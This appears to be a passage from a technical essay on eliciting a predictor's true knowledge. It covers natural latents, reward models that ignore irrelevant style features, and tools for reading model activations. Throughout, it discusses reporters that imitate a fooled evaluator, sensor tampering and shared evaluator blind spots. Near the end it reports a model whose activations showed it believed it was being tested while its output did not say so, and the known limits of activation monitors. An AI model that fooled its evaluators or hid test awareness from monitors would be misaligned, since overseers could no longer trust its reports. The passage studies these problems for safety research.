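The political test is harder in this respect because the model never saw a neutral example. Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers with one of four slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. With the new label "UNBIASED", the model was even-handed on 64.8% of paired questions, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. The original model, given the same instruction and no slanted training, reached 82.0%, though it also refused to answer more often. The labels thus recovered a little under half of the even-handedness lost through slanted training. The model had presumably learned what "unbiased" means before this training, since the slanted answers alone don't define a neutral point between them.

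This is extrapolation, because the perfect evaluator is outside the range of evaluators who supplied the feedback. In the vault example, developers could label each case with the camera flaws that the evaluator checks for. That would rule out a reporter that always simulates the same person, because the rewarded answer changes with the label. But it would not rule out a reporter that simulates an observer who checks for every flaw known to people. That reporter may give the wrong answer even when the label describes an evaluator whom nothing can fool. Adding more labelled evaluators helps if they differ in what can fool them, but no number of them would reveal a weakness that they all share.

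### Concepts that two models must share

A predictor may have no concept that corresponds to "diamond", a problem called ontology mismatch. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that some concepts must be translatable between any two models that meet certain conditions.

They consider two agents that give the same probabilities for two observable parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each agent explains how the parts are related with its own latent variable, $\Lambda$. Two properties are important:

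- $\Lambda$ satisfies *mediation* if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once we know $\Lambda$. It then accounts for everything that the two parts have in common.
- $\Lambda$ satisfies *redundancy* if we can work it out from $X_1$ alone and also from $X_2$ alone.

A *natural latent* has both properties. The temperature of a gas in a closed container is approximately a natural latent. We can estimate it from any reasonably large region of the gas, and once we know it, knowing the detailed motion of molecules in one region barely helps us predict their motion in a distant one.

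The main theorem is that any variable that satisfies mediation determines any variable that satisfies redundancy. To prove this when both properties hold exactly, suppose $\Lambda$ mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, and $\Lambda'=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$ is redundant. For a fixed value of $\Lambda$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. But both equal $\Lambda'$, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant. So each value of $\Lambda$ determines the value of $\Lambda'$.

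Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two halves of the stone in the vault. If you can tell what the stone is made of from either half, and nothing else connects the halves, the material is a natural latent. Any predictor that gives the same probabilities for the halves, and has a variable that explains their relation, must then contain the information about the material, even if it has no separate variable for diamonds.

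The theorem also has a converse. If the evaluator's concept mediates but isn't redundant, she has no such guarantee, because the other agent could use $X_1$ as its latent variable. $X_1$ mediates trivially, since once we know $X_1$, we can't learn anything more about it from $X_2$. But her concept is a function of $X_1$ only if $X_1$ alone determines it. The same argument applies if the other agent uses $X_2$.

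The natural latent therefore depends on which parts of the world we choose. If $X_1$ is the camera image and $X_2$ is the weight on the scale, a picture over the lens and a rock on the scale reproduce both readings. The natural latent is then whether the readings *look* as if the diamond is there. A fact whose only trace is in one place, such as a mark on the lens, can't be redundant across two places.

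Small approximation errors can also hide the cases that matter most. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin with an unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. Either batch nearly always shows whether most flips in the other are heads, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits (a fair coin flip has an uncertainty of one bit). Their theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. That error is small for coins, but it is larger than the total uncertainty about whether tampering has occurred, which is only about 0.011 bits if tampering occurs in one case out of 1,000. A translation could meet the same error limit and lose all information about tampering, and training might then make tampering common.

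The theorem guarantees that some function exactly translates the predictor's variable into the evaluator's, but it doesn't show how to find that function or how complicated it is. It therefore deals with ontology mismatch but gives no reason to favour an honest reporter over one that predicts what the evaluator will think.

### Ratings that stay the same when the style changes

A related approach looks for the features of an answer that really determine its rating. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split a reward model's internal representation into two parts. One part should contain what matters for the rating, and the reward depends only on it. The other should contain irrelevant features, such as length. They prove that the relevant factor is identified, up to a one-to-one relabelling of its values, if the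 answer determines both factors and three further conditions hold:

1. The data come from several environments that differ only in the irrelevant features, and these differ enough that any event that depends on them has a different probability in at least two environments.
2. The learned representation has the same distribution in every environment.
3. The relevant factor is the least information that is enough to predict ratings as well as possible, and the learned representation is also enough.

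If the learned representation depended on length, one of its values would be more common in one environment than in another, which condition 2 rules out. So the representation must depend only on the relevant factor. If it merged two values of that factor, it would contain less information and still be enough to predict the ratings, which contradicts condition 3.

The first condition requires more variety than it may seem to. Suppose half of all reports are accurate, and the environments change how many reports are long, equally for accurate and inaccurate ones. Consider a feature that is 1 for reports that are either accurate and long or inaccurate and short. Half of the reports have this feature in every environment, so the evaluator can't tell from its distribution that it depends on length. But if one environment makes 80% of the accurate reports long and leaves the inaccurate ones at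 50%, the share rises to 65%. The evaluator therefore has to vary length separately for accurate and inaccurate reports, which requires some way to tell them apart.

The "relevant factor" is also relevant to the *ratings*. If raters can't recognize invented figures, the factor that predicts their ratings is how accurate a report looks. In the vault example, it would be whether the image shows a diamond. The theorem can remove features the raters ignore, but not add an outcome they can't see.

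Yang and colleagues trained their reward model without separate environments. They trained a small network to predict the ratings from the second part of the representation, and adjusted the representation to make this harder. This keeps useful predictors of the ratings out of the second part but doesn't keep irrelevant ones out of the first, so they added a penalty that limits how much information the first part can hold.

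The results are still good for the irrelevant features that the researchers tested. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. On test sets similar to the training data, with the phrase added at random, a standard reward model chose the better answer 11.4 percentage points less often than one trained on clean data. Their model lost only 1.7 points. In mathematics, their model gave a lower reward in 86.1% of cases when a correct final answer was replaced with a wrong one, compared with 65.0% for the standard model. Anyone can see these features in the text, so the method corrected mistakes that a better reader might also have avoided.

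### Reading a model's internals

Developers can also examine how a model computes its answers. This provides new evidence because two systems that behave identically throughout training may have different activations. If researchers could alter the activations that represent the diamond while leaving the predicted image unchanged, an honest reporter's answer should change, but an evaluation simulator's should not. To run this test, they would have to know which activations represent the diamond.

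Interest in such methods has grown partly because behaviour is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team, which used to aim for a complete account of how neural networks work, now concentrates on work that could help with safety within 18 months, including monitors that read activations directly. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from full reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

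*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for turning a model's activations into ordinary text. A *natural language autoencoder* has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the method to find cases where the model's activations encoded a belief that it was in a test, but its output didn't mention this. They supported these findings with other methods.

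A reliable translator of this kind would be more useful than a reporter to someone guarding a vault. If the predictor represents the picture over the lens, the evaluator could read about it directly, but she would need a reason to believe the translation. Anthropic explains in its summary of the method that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so the researchers can't check a description directly and instead judge it by the reconstruction.

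Reconstruction leaves the meaning of the words open. Let $V$ be the part that turns an activation $h$ into text, and $R$ the part that turns text back into an activation. Take any one-to-one relabelling $\pi$ of texts, such as swapping "the diamond is there" with "the diamond is gone". If $V$ applies the swap and $R$ undoes it, the reconstruction is unchanged:

$$R\big(\pi^{-1}(\pi(V(h)))\big)=R(V(h)).$$

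Both versions get the same score on every activation, however many the researchers collect. The ordinary meaning is much more plausible because both parts start from a model that already uses words in the ordinary way, and a swap would have to arise in both at once. This is a reasonable assumption about training, but the score doesn't test it. A false detail in a description is a more likely failure. If the second part ignores the detail, the reconstruction is no worse, so training doesn't penalize it.

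Other methods rely on different assumptions. *LatentQA* (2026) trains a model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. The main difficulty is obtaining activations with correct descriptions, and LatentQA generates these descriptions artificially. Its answers therefore depend on whether the descriptions match what the activations contain. The *J++ lens* of Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, needs no written descriptions. It lists the concepts represented at each layer by measuring how small changes in activations carry through the model, and it discards the noisiest measurements. In their preliminary tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. A list of concepts can still be ambiguous. If "diamond" and "camera" both appear, the model could be representing a diamond in front of the camera or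 a picture of a diamond on the camera's lens.

Reading a system's internals therefore moves part of the ambiguity from the system to the reader of its activations. This is useful because researchers can test the reader. They can compare readers that rest on different assumptions, change an activation and see whether behaviour changes as the description predicts, or train a model with a hidden flaw and ask others to find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the third test with AI agents as investigators. Agents with access to the translations did better than those without, and could succeed even without seeing the training data that produced the flaw.

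Such a test is another kind of trusted case. It supports the reader's other findings only if flaws that researchers plant look similar inside a model to flaws that arise in ordinary training, and nobody has established how often they do. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. Anthropic already uses translations of activations to monitor deployed models, but Lindsey doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.
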